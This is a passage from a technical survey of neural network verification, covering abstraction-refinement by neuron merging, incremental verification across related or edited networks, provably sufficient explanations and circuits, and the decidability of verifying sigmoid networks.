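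Merging can therefore make a proof much faster if the constraint holds by a wide enough margin that the raised output still satisfies it. It can also find a violation quickly when violations are common, although a direct search would often find one too. When the margin is thin, the loop may have to restore most of the original network.

### Searching before verifying

Zhao and colleagues speed up the loop with direct search. Before calling Marabou on a merged network, their tool runs an adversarial attack, which starts from a random allowed input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If the attack finds a spurious counterexample, the tool refines the merged network. It calls Marabou only when the attack fails.

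With a three-hour limit, this tool solved 62 of the 90 "clear of conflict" queries, compared with 41 for CEGAR-NN. It made an average of 1.00 calls to Marabou per query, the minimum for a proof.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, tried to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the constraint as well as the network. In their example, the network computes y = 3ReLU(10x) + 4ReLU(x) for x between 20 and 21, and the constraint forbids outputs above 800. The real output is between 680 and 714. Merging the two neurons gives y = 7ReLU(10x), which is between 1,400 and 1,470, so every allowed input is a spurious counterexample. The only possible refinement restores the original network. The merged output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the real one, so the method can raise the limit from 800 to 1,486. The merged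 network satisfies this new limit, which proves that the original network satisfies the old one.

CEGARETTE finished 2,674 queries on ACAS Xu and digit-recognition networks, compared with 1,618 for CEGAR-NN, though it finished fewer on one of the digit networks. It's unclear why CEGARETTE did better overall, because raising the limit cannot prove anything new. Let U be the upper bound on the original output and L the lower bound on the merged output. The method raises the limit from c to c + L − U. The merged output is never below L, so it can satisfy the new limit only if U ≤ c, and then U alone proves the constraint. In the example, U is 714, which is already below the original limit of 800.

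### Freezing neurons and undoing merges in order

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, improved the merging itself in a tool called NARv. They sort neurons only into raising and lowering ones, which at most doubles the network's size. This is enough because two neurons of the same kind never have outgoing weights of opposite signs to the same neuron in the next layer, so the argument for adding up the weights still holds.

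NARv can also freeze a neuron by replacing it with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron is raising and its lower bound if it is lowering, so freezing never lowers the output. NARv adds the constant's contribution to the biases of the next layer and deletes the neuron. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the original network returns 5 on the input (1, 1). Merging two neurons raises this to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7. NARv estimates how much accuracy each option would lose and chooses the one that loses less.

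Undoing merges in the wrong order can produce a network that is no longer an over-approximation, because the result of a merge can depend on earlier merges in neighbouring layers. Suppose raising neurons p and q feed raising neurons r and s, with weight 1 from p to r and from q to s, and weight 0 from p to s and from q to r. Merging r and s first gives p and q an outgoing weight of 1 each, and merging p and q then adds these to get 2. Merging p and q first gives the merged neuron a weight of 1 to both r and s, and merging r and s then keeps the maximum, which is 1.

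NARv therefore keeps a dependency graph, which records the earlier steps that each merge or freeze relied on. It undoes a step only if no remaining step relies on it. Liu and colleagues prove that the output of every network refined this way lies between the original network's output and the previous approximation's. The graph has no cycles, so NARv can always find a step to undo until it has restored the original network.

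NARv and both settings of CEGAR-NN were tested on 900 robustness queries at each of four sizes of input change, with a limit of one hour per query. The headline result, that NARv was 11.6 and 26.6 times faster than the two settings, comes from the smallest change. The average times there were 50 seconds for NARv, 629 seconds for CEGAR-NN with early stopping and 1,373 seconds with full merging. With larger changes, the number of solved queries also differed widely.

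| Largest input change | Solved, NARv | Solved, CEGAR-NN (early stopping) | Solved, CEGAR-NN (full merging) | Final hidden neurons, NARv | Final hidden neurons, CEGAR-NN (early stopping) | Final hidden neurons, CEGAR-NN (full merging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 | 271 | 860 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 | 210 | 882 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 | 212 | 887 | 784 |
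| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 | 229 | 884 | 684 |

The original networks have 300 hidden neurons each, so CEGAR-NN typically reached its answers on networks more than twice that size. NARv's final networks were only 10 to 30% smaller than the originals.

NARv helped most on hard queries. On a digit-recognition network with 512 hidden neurons, NARv took 100 seconds on average for the smallest input change, while plain Marabou took 60. For the largest change, NARv solved 20 of 25 queries within ten hours each, while Marabou solved 7. On a network for small colour photographs, NARv solved 7 of 12 queries at each of the two largest changes, and Marabou solved none.

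Liu and colleagues also improved the results of another exact verifier, Planet, but they didn't test NARv with verifiers based on fast approximate bounds, so their results don't show whether merging would help a tool such as α,β-CROWN.

### Convolutional networks

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) uses this structure to remove neurons without merging them. Its tool, CNN-Abs, cuts the connections into a layer deep in the network, so that each neuron in that layer becomes an input that can take any value within its computed bounds. CNN-Abs then deletes the earlier neurons that no longer affect the output.

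Cutting connections discards information about how neurons depend on each other. Suppose a network computes x − x using two neurons, with x between −1 and 1. Its output is always 0, but after a cut that makes one neuron independent of the other, the output can reach 2. We can still use the cut network to prove that the original output never reaches 5, but not that it stays below 1. Refinement restores some of the connections and the deleted neurons that fed them.

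On 900 robustness queries about three digit-recognition networks, with a one-hour limit per query, CNN-Abs solved 13% more than plain Marabou. On the queries both solved, it took 15.7% less time on average. Nearly all of the gain came from constraints that hold, which CNN-Abs usually proved on a small network after few refinements. When a constraint was false, it often had to restore the whole network and saved no time. CEGAR-NN, in contrast, refuted false constraints very quickly on ACAS Xu. The results probably differ because violations were much rarer here, occurring in only 49 of the 575 queries that either tool solved.

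In CNN-Abs, a spurious counterexample triggers refinement but doesn't determine which neurons to restore. Ostrovsky and colleagues compared a random order with five ways of ranking the neurons, based on their position in the image or their typical values. The choice made little difference to the overall results.

### Proofs about a network the solver never saw

When a verifier reports that a merged network is safe, the conclusion about the original network depends on the verifier, the merging rule and the code for both. Zhao and colleagues found that Marabou had wrongly declared a merged network safe in 28 of the 90 "clear of conflict" queries. Some developers of Marabou and CEGAR-NN confirmed the problem and traced it to networks that contain both very small and very large weights. Merging may make such networks more common, because it adds up outgoing weights.

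The constraint held for the original network in all 28 cases, so the final answers happened to be correct. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz used the same queries and the same two tools in their experiments, so some of the 58 queries they solved may also rest on false proofs.

Some verifiers, including a version of Marabou, can produce a proof that a separate program checks. Marabou's proof is a tree that follows its case splits, and it can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Until recently, these verifiers could not produce proofs when they used a smaller network in place of the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a proof in two parts:

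1. a proof that the smaller network never reaches a forbidden output;
2. a proof that the smaller network allows everything the original can do on the specified inputs.

Together, the two parts prove the constraint for the original network. Marabou can already produce the first part, so the new work is in the second.

The second part is designed for CORA, a verification toolbox entered in VNN-COMP 2025. CORA merges neurons differently from CEGAR-NN. It finds neurons in the same layer with similar ranges, deletes them, and replaces their combined contribution to the next layer with an interval. In the paper's example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, so their total contribution is between −0.55 and −0.45. CORA removes all three and adds that interval to the next neuron's bias.

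For each input, the smaller network then returns a range of outputs that always contains the original network's output. Because the range has both a lower and an upper limit, CORA doesn't need to separate neurons that raise the output from those that lower it, or reduce the constraint to a single output. Marabou can handle the interval by treating the bias as an extra input with a limited range.

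To check the second part of the proof, a program needs the original network, the constraint and the smaller network. It goes through the layers in order and confirms that the remaining weights match the original ones and that each interval covers the contribution of the deleted neurons. The program can be fairly simple because it doesn't have to choose which neurons to merge. It can also use exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors.

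Producing proofs slows a verifier down, so the proposed method first runs the refinement loop without them. When the verifier reports that a smaller network is safe, the method runs a proof-producing verifier on that network. If this fails to produce a proof, the method refines the network and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect the resulting proofs to be shorter than proofs about the full network, but they had not yet implemented or tested the method in their 2025 paper.

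## Related queries: robustness radii, explanations and edited networks

The refinement loop is incremental within a single query, adding detail to an approximation step by step until it can answer that query. Verification can also be incremental across queries, when a verifier reuses information from one query in the next. This matters because many tasks take dozens or hundreds of queries about the same network. For example, to find how much an image can change before a classifier assigns it a different label, a verifier checks one size of change after another, and most verifiers start each check from scratch.

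### Conflicts that stay valid

When a branch-and-bound verifier proves that a branch contains no violation, it normally discards the branch without recording why. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (March 2026), Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues record the branch's combination of active and inactive ReLUs as a conflict clause, as NeuralSAT does, and keep it for later queries.

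They prove that a conflict clause remains valid for every narrower query, meaning a query on the same network whose input region and forbidden outputs lie inside those of the earlier query. If an input with the recorded combination of active and inactive ReLUs violated the constraint in the narrower query, it would also lie in the earlier query's input region, and its output would be forbidden there too. Since the network is the same, the same ReLUs would be active, so the earlier query would have a violation with the combination that the clause rules out, which is a contradiction.

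Two robustness radii show why the direction matters. In this example, the network is y = ReLU(x − 0.3), x lies within some radius of 0, and outputs must stay below 0.1.

At radius 0.5, the verifier splits on the ReLU. If the ReLU is inactive, the output is 0, so the verifier records a clause saying that no violation has an inactive ReLU. If the ReLU is active, x = 0.5 gives an output of 0.2, which is a real violation. The recorded clause still holds at radius 0.2, so the verifier only has to check the active case. The ReLU is active only when x is above 0.3, which is outside the region, so the network is safe at radius 0.2.

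A clause learned at a larger radius can safely be reused at a smaller one, but a clause learned at a smaller radius may not hold at a larger one. For example, suppose the verifier starts at radius 0.2 and records a clause saying that no violation has an active ReLU. At radius 0.5 this is false, because x = 0.5 is a violation with an active ReLU. A verifier that reused the clause there would discard every violation and wrongly declare the network safe.

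Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou. At the start of a query, a SAT solver loads the inherited clauses. After Marabou computes bounds for each branch, the SAT solver compares the ReLUs fixed so far with the clauses. If the fixed ReLUs include a combination already ruled out, Marabou drops the branch. If they match all but one of the choices in such a combination, Marabou can fix the remaining ReLU the other way without splitting it. The clauses remove only cases that contain no violation, so a complete verifier stays complete.

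### Radii and split inputs

The robustness radius of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Elsaleh and colleagues look for it with a binary search, repeatedly testing a radius between the largest one proved safe and the smallest one known to contain a violation. Each query reuses clauses from all earlier queries at larger radii. Those queries must have found a violation or run out of time, since a proof of safety at a larger radius would also cover the smaller one. They usually stopped before the search was complete, which limits how many clauses they could provide.

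Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST digits, with a network of two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The average time per digit fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. Marabou determined the radius within the time limit for 185 digits, up from 160, which still left more than four-fifths unsolved. It recorded an average of 107 clauses per digit, but they closed a branch or fixed a ReLU only about eight times. One likely reason is that each clause contains every choice made on the way to the contradiction, including choices that played no part in it. Shorter clauses would apply more often, but finding them takes extra computation, and Elsaleh and colleagues leave that search to future work.

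Splitting the input region gives a more regular pattern of reuse. If Marabou cannot answer a query within a time limit, it cuts the widest input range in half and checks each half. Each half is a narrower query, so Marabou can reuse everything it learned in the failed attempt. Elsaleh and colleagues tried this on 491 queries that arose while training a certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. Reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and raised the number of queries solved from 489 to all 491. They left out another 189 queries from the same training run because Marabou answered them without splitting. Each took less than five seconds, so including them would hardly change the result.

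This is the larger of the two gains, although the verifier recorded only about eight clauses per query and used them fewer than two times on average. A clause that applies early in a search can remove much of it, so the number of uses is a poor measure of the benefit.

### Explanations that come with a proof

Explaining a prediction also takes many queries. Suppose a network assigns an image to class t. A set of pixels is a *provably sufficient explanation* if the network still assigns the image to class t whenever those pixels keep their values and every other pixel changes by at most ε. A verifier can check a given set with one query. The input region is a box with zero width in the fixed pixels, and the forbidden outputs are those in which another class scores higher than t.

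The set of all pixels is always sufficient, so researchers look for a minimal set, from which no pixel can be removed without losing sufficiency. Whether a set is sufficient depends on ε. If the network is robust to every change of size ε, even the empty set is sufficient. An explanation in this sense means only that fixing these pixels keeps the answer the same when the others change by a given amount, which is narrower than what people usually mean by the reason for a decision.

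The standard method begins with every pixel fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the answer cannot change, the pixel stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the explanation. One pass is enough because freeing more pixels only widens the region, so there is no need to retry a pixel that could not be freed. The result is minimal, but trying the pixels in a different order may give a smaller set.

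Conflict reuse doesn't fit this search well, because conflicts carry over only to narrower queries and every success frees more pixels, which widens the region. The search produces narrower queries only when it fails to free a group of pixels and fixes some of them again. In the third experiment by Elsaleh and colleagues, only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced any conflicts that a later query could inherit. For those 70, after the first 20 seconds, the version with reuse tended to reach small explanations sooner, but its final explanations were only slightly smaller, averaging 844.2 features instead of 848.5.

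### Refining the network behind an explanation

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) makes each query easier instead. It merges neurons as CORA does, so the smaller network gives a range for each class that contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score for class t is at least as high as the highest possible score for every other class, the fixed pixels are sufficient for the original network too.

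For each pixel, the method works as follows.

1. Build a small network for the query in which this pixel is free as well.
2. If the small network proves that the answer cannot change, free the pixel for good.
3. Otherwise, take the counterexample and run the original network on it. If the original's answer changes, the pixel must stay in the explanation.
4. If the original's answer does not change, the counterexample is spurious. Restore some of the merged neurons and try again.

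Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified network that has three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes. On the input (0, 1, 1), the class scores are 15 and 46, so the network predicts class 2. When inputs 2 and 3 are fixed and input 1 can take any value from 0 to 1, the hidden neurons have the ranges [3, 5], [3, 5] and [6, 7]. Merging all three neurons gives a single range, [3, 7]. Their weights for class 1 are 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 4, so the class 1 score lies between 4 × 3 = 12 and 4 × 7 = 28. The class 2 score, calculated the same way, lies between 31 and 59. Class 2 therefore always scores higher, which proves that inputs 2 and 3 are sufficient for the prediction.

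With only input 3 fixed, the ranges become [4, 28] and [17, 59]. They overlap, so we cannot use the small network to prove that input 3 is sufficient. Separating the third neuron from the other two narrows the ranges to [8, 22] and [37, 55]. These no longer overlap, so input 3 is sufficient on its own.

The process must end, because there are finitely many pixels and at worst it restores the full network for each one. Bassan and colleagues prove that it returns the same explanation as the standard method on the full network, assuming the verifier can answer every query about that network. If the verifier runs out of time, the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

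They compared the two methods on three sets of images. The average time per image fell by 41% on MNIST digits (from 208 to 122 seconds), by 36% on CIFAR-10 (from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds) and by 56% on traffic signs (from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds). Explaining the classification of one traffic sign still took almost three hours on average. When they stopped both methods after 100 seconds on the digits, the average explanation had 204 of the 784 pixels instead of 409.

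Abstraction without refinement accounts for some of these gains. Bassan and colleagues also tested abstract networks of a fixed size. On CIFAR-10, keeping 90% of the neurons throughout gave explanations of 311 pixels under the time limit, almost as small as the full method's 308 and well below the original network's 449. On the digits, the best fixed size gave 286 pixels, compared with 204 for the full method, so adjusting the size during the search helped.

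The main alternative is to test sampled images, without proof. Anchors, a popular method of this kind, took about half a second per digit image. When Bassan and colleagues checked its explanations with a verifier, only 25% were sufficient on the digits, 17% on the traffic signs and 3% on CIFAR-10.

### Circuits with guarantees

A sufficient explanation concerns a network's inputs, whereas mechanistic interpretability looks for *circuits*, small sets of internal components that produce a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers hold all the other components at constant values, which is called patching, and compare the circuit's output with the full network's. They usually do this only on a sample of inputs, so the outputs may differ on inputs they haven't tested.

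Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a paper from February 2026, use verifiers to cover whole regions. They define two guarantees.

An *input-robust* circuit has an output within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input in a region, such as all inputs within ε of some reference images. Checking this involves building a combined network that feeds the same input to the original and a copy of the circuit, then querying whether their outputs can differ by more than δ for some input in the region.

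A circuit is *patching-robust* if its output on each reference image stays within δ of the full network's for all values that the other components take on inputs in the region, so the property does not depend on a particular choice of constants. The combined network for this query has two separate inputs, one for the circuit and one that determines the other components' values.

Both guarantees have finite encodings for a ReLU network if linear inequalities can express the distance. The encodings require a network up to twice the original size. Hadad and colleagues ran these queries with α,β-CROWN on standard image classifiers and report that very small changes could break the agreement of circuits found by sampling.

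They also want circuits to be small, and this is harder to guarantee than for explanations. Fixing more pixels never makes an explanation insufficient, but adding a component to a circuit can spoil it. Their example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output combines all six components with ⊕. Pairs of equal components cancel out, so the network computes x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also computes x₂, but no longer does if any single component is removed. Removing both v₂ and v₃, however, leaves v₁, which computes x₂ on its own.

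A search that removes components one at a time until none can go may therefore stop too early, even though the number of queries it needs can grow with the square of the number of components. A binary search needs far fewer queries, but it only guarantees that at least one component of the result is essential. The one-at-a-time search cannot stop too early if adding components never breaks a correct circuit. In that case, if removing a group left a correct circuit, putting back all but one of its components would keep the circuit correct, so the search would have found that one component to remove.

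In the same example, the circuit {v₂, v₄} also produces x₂, by computing x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), and neither of its components works alone. It passes the same test as {v₁} but computes x₂ differently. A proof that a circuit matches the network's output over a region therefore does not show that the circuit is the only mechanism. Nor does it show that a person would find the circuit easy to understand.

### Carrying conflicts to a refined network

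The queries so far all concern the same network. When the network changes, the theorem about narrower queries no longer applies, but a similar argument works inside the CEGAR loop. CEGAR-NN restarts its search from scratch each time it separates merged neurons.

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a method that carries conflict clauses from the merged network to its refinement. In the paper's example, the constraint forbids outputs above 14. The verifier finds that the merged network has no violation when a certain merged neuron is active. It then finds a violation with that neuron inactive, at the input (0, 1), where the merged network returns 16. The original network returns 9 there, so the counterexample is spurious and the method splits the merged neuron back into the original two. The verifier can then use its first finding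 to rule out violations in which both restored neurons are active. Once it has fixed one of them as active, it can set the other to inactive without exploring the alternative.

This is sound because of how CEGAR-NN merges neurons. The refined network's output is never higher than the merged network's, so any violation in the refined network is also a violation in the merged one. The merged neuron, which in this example raises the output, has a value at least as large as each of the two it replaced, so it is active whenever either of them is. A violation with both restored neurons active would also be a violation of the merged network with the merged neuron active, which the verifier has already ruled out.

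Elboher and colleagues implemented residual reasoning in Marabou for the ACAS Xu networks. Its practical drawback is that it needs a verifier that records and accepts clauses, whereas CEGAR-NN can use any verifier unmodified.

### Edited networks

Developers also change networks after verifying them. They store the weights with fewer digits to make the network faster (quantization), train it further on new data, or correct a fault. Old conflict clauses can then be false, because the new network is neither an over-approximation nor a refinement of the old one. In the example with two radii, the network y = ReLU(x − 0.3) had no violation with an active ReLU at radius 0.2. If an edit changes the network to y = ReLU(x − 0.1), then x = 0.2 activates the ReLU and gives an output of 0.1, which is a violation.

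Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the old search's case splits without assuming that its conclusions still hold. The splits form a tree whose leaves together cover every possible input, whatever the weights are. If the verifier can prove the constraint for every leaf on the new network, the constraint holds for that network. If a leaf is inconclusive, the verifier splits it further as usual. The method is therefore sound and complete for any edit that leaves the arrangement of neurons unchanged.

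Their tool, IVAN, saves work in three ways.

- It starts from the leaves of the old tree. In one small example, the old search needed nine bound calculations, but only five of them were for leaves, and those five are enough to verify the edited network.
- It scores each split by how much it improved the bound in the old search, and gives these scores some weight when it chooses new splits.
- It removes splits that barely helped. It keeps the branch whose bound is closest to the bound before the split and discards the other. In the example, this leaves three bound calculations.

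Ugare and colleagues prove how large an edit the unpruned tree can tolerate, though only for changes to the last layer. Suppose the constraint is c·y ≥ 0, and the edit adds a table of numbers E to the last layer's weights. If v is the list of values entering that layer, the edit changes c·y by at most ‖c‖ ‖E‖ ‖v‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The old tree still proves the constraint if

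‖E‖ ≤ m / (‖c‖ V)

where m is the smallest margin by which the old proof succeeded and V is the largest possible value of ‖v‖. A proof that only just succeeded may therefore not survive even a tiny edit.

In the experiments, the edits affected the whole network. The table gives the overall speedup over verifying the edited network from scratch, so a number below 1 means IVAN was slower. The random edits changed each weight by the percentage shown.

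| Network | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Rounding to 16 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 8 bits, and IVAN's speedup was larger with 16-bit weights on every network. This was also true on ACAS Xu, where IVAN split the inputs instead of the ReLUs and was 9.5 times faster for 16-bit weights and 3.1 times faster for 8-bit weights. Difficult queries benefited most. In the best case, pruning reduced a tree of 345 nodes to 28, and the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. The comparison for the image networks used a verifier that solves a linear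 program for each bound, so it's unclear how much IVAN would speed up a tool that computes bounds faster, such as α,β-CROWN.

A large edit removes the benefit of reusing old splits because they no longer suit the new network. IVAN still has to check every leaf it inherited, and many may need further splits, while a fresh search could have chosen better splits and needed fewer cases. The answer is still correct, but it takes longer to reach.

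### Rechecking old proofs leaf by leaf

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, reuse more of the old search. Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) method, which means it combines logical choices with arithmetic. It closes a branch when it finds a linear equation that cannot hold within the ranges of its variables. Yang and colleagues' tool, DeepInc, returns to each closed branch, recomputes the ranges for the edited network and checks whether the same kind of contradiction still appears. If it doesn't, DeepInc searches that branch again.

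If the original network had a violation, DeepInc first searches the branch where Reluplex found it. It then tries the branches that the old search never reached, starting with those that differ in the fewest ReLU choices, and finally the closed branches.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepInc on five ACAS Xu networks, changing the weights at random by up to 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 5%. In some tests they changed all the weights and in others only 10 to 50% of them. DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases and took half as long in total. The gain came mainly from finding violations, which DeepInc did about 42 times as fast. When the constraint held, it was 1.6 times as fast.

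The share of old proofs that DeepInc could reuse hardly depended on the size of the edit, unlike IVAN's gains. It stayed between 86% and 89% for edits that changed all the weights, even by 5%. But the networks were small, and every edited network gave the same verification result as its original.

More disruptive edits can make DeepInc slower than Marabou. In every slower case that had a violation, the violation was in a different branch from the original one, so DeepInc searched the old branch first without finding it. When DeepInc found a violation faster than Marabou, over 90% of the violations were still in the old branch.

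## Smooth activations and transformers: when refinement need not end

The methods described so far are guaranteed to end because each can refine its approximation until it is exact, branch and bound by fixing every ReLU as active or inactive, and CEGAR-NN by restoring every neuron. The earliest refinement loop for neural networks could not make its approximation exact in this way. Its networks used the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

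### Boxes around a curve

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) cover the sigmoid σ with rectangles. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is ¼, so it rises by at most p/4 over any interval of length p. If x lies between kp and (k + 1)p for some integer k, then σ(x) lies between σ(kp) and σ(kp) + p/4. With p = 0.5, eight of these rectangles cover the middle of the curve, and two more cover its flat ends.

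Their tool, NeVer, passes this approximation to a solver for linear constraints. If the solver finds a violation, it returns a small range for each input, and NeVer runs the real network on the midpoints. If the violation is spurious, NeVer divides p by 1.1, which shrinks every box, and tries again. Pulina and Tacchella call this "counterexample-triggered" refinement, because the counterexample determines when to refine but not where.

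One test of NeVer used a network with only three hidden neurons, which predicts the position of a robot arm's hand along one axis from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, so the network should never predict a position outside that range. The network's typical error in cross-validation was 2.4 centimetres, but NeVer found inputs for which it predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre.

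| Permitted range (metres) | Answer | Rounds of the loop | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

The slowest queries are the two on either side of the network's true extreme. Starting with small boxes does not save time. For the widest range, the solver needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

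When Pulina and Tacchella retrained the network on spurious counterexamples during the loop, the range they could prove shrank from ±0.575 to ±0.45. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), a blog commentary, objects that a designer could simply clamp the output to the permitted range. Clamping would satisfy the constraint, but the prediction could still be wrong.

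According to *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), verifiers for sigmoid-like activations at the time approximated the curve only once, so they could make no further progress if the proof failed. The paper proposes a new refinement loop for these activations, partly because most image-generating networks use sigmoid or tanh in their output layer.

### Why the loop may never end

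The network y = σ(x) + σ(−x) always outputs exactly 1, so it satisfies a constraint that forbids outputs above 1. At x = 0, however, the approximation allows each neuron to be as high as 0.5 + p/4, so the output can reach 1 + p/2. This exceeds 1 for every p, so each refinement leads to another spurious counterexample.

The ReLU network y = 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) had a similar problem, but one split solved it because each half of a ReLU is a straight line. No part of the sigmoid is straight, so any finite number of boxes or lines leaves a gap, although sloping lines fit more closely than boxes.

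The loop does end if the real outputs all stay below the limit by some margin. If the constraint forbids only outputs above 1.01, the proof succeeds once p is 0.02 or less, which takes 34 refinements from p = 0.5. More generally, if a network has one hidden layer whose outgoing weights have absolute values summing to C, the approximate output for any input differs from the real one by at most Cp/4. If every real output is below the limit by at least m, a solver that checks individual inputs against the boxes can prove the constraint once p is at most 4m/C.

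The loop can also run forever on a network that violates its constraint, because the solver might keep returning inputs whose real outputs are just within the limit. Having the solver return the input with the highest approximate output avoids this. As p shrinks, the real output at that input approaches the true maximum, which is above the limit.

### The exponential function problem

The example above is easy to settle with algebra, since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). A different kind of algorithm might therefore answer every query about sigmoid networks, but nobody knows whether one exists.

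Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about the real numbers is true if the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". In the 1950s he asked whether this remains true if the statements can also use the exponential function, and the question is still open. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm for deciding these extended statements exists exactly when a sound and complete verifier exists for networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

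In one direction, verification queries translate directly into Tarski's problem. The condition y = σ(x) is the same as (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, and the other activations have similar translations, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would answer every verification query.

For the other direction, Isac and colleagues build arithmetic out of activation functions. A query can fix a neuron's output and leave the verifier to find its input, which inverts the activation function. For x between 0 and 1, this gives the logarithm:

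σ⁻¹(x) − 2tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

For larger x, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x. Logarithms make multiplication possible because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and inverting the logarithm gives the exponential. A verification query can only express that suitable values exist, whereas Tarski's statements can also contain "for all". The proof therefore uses a theorem by Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie that reduces Tarski's problem to purely existential statements about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)).

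The second direction depends on NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, an algorithm for Tarski's problem would still give a complete verifier, but such a verifier might exist even if Tarski's problem has no algorithm.

None of this shows that verifying sigmoid networks is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every query. Pulina and Tacchella wrote in 2010 that the theories needed for such functions are undecidable. That is true of some theories that include the sine function, because its endlessly repeating zeros can encode the whole numbers. But it is not known whether the theory of the real numbers with only the exponential added is decidable, a question called Tarski's problem. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) recounts another result by Macintyre and Wilkie, that this theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true.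 This unproved conjecture limits the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. It matters because computing more digits can show that two expressions differ but never that they are equal.

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) proves one case without the conjecture, that of sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer and rational weights. Replacing exponentials of the inputs with new variables leaves only polynomials. The substitution doesn't work for a second layer, which takes exponentials of sigmoids. The theorem also requires e raised to each bias to be rational. Since e raised to any nonzero rational number is irrational, a network with ordinary stored biases, which are rational, would need slight adjustments to qualify, although Ivanov and colleagues call their assumptions mild.

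Even if an algorithm exists, it may be slow. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites a result by Wurm for networks with activations such as arctan, the Gaussian e^(−x²) and ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU). Wurm showed that if some nodes can pass their values on unchanged, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is decidable but at least as hard as any in NP.

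### Accepting a tolerance

Allowing a small numerical error makes the problem decidable. A problem is δ-decidable if an algorithm always gives one of two answers for any chosen tolerance δ above zero:

- no violation exists;
- a violation exists if every condition in the query is relaxed by δ.

The answer "no violation" is exact. A reported violation can be a false alarm, but only when the network comes within the tolerance of violating the constraint.

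Take y = σ(x) + σ(−x) again, with δ = 0.01 applied only to the output limit. If the constraint forbids outputs above 1.02, the relaxed limit is 1.01. No output exceeds it, so the algorithm must report that the network is safe. If the original limit is 1.005, the relaxed limit is 0.995, which every output exceeds. The algorithm can then report either safety or a violation, although the network is safe. If the original limit is 0.9, the algorithm must report a violation.

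The box method can do this by stopping at p = 0.02. Any remaining counterexample has a real output no more than 0.01 below the limit, so the tool can report it as a violation within the tolerance. A smaller δ narrows the ambiguous zone but requires more boxes. When the true maximum exactly equals the limit, as in the first version of this example, no positive δ removes the ambiguity.

Ivanov and colleagues prove δ-decidability for sigmoid networks by translating them into differential equations, to which an existing theorem applies. This translation works because the sigmoid's slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The tolerance δ applies to every condition, including those that define the neurons, so small errors in early layers can grow in later ones.

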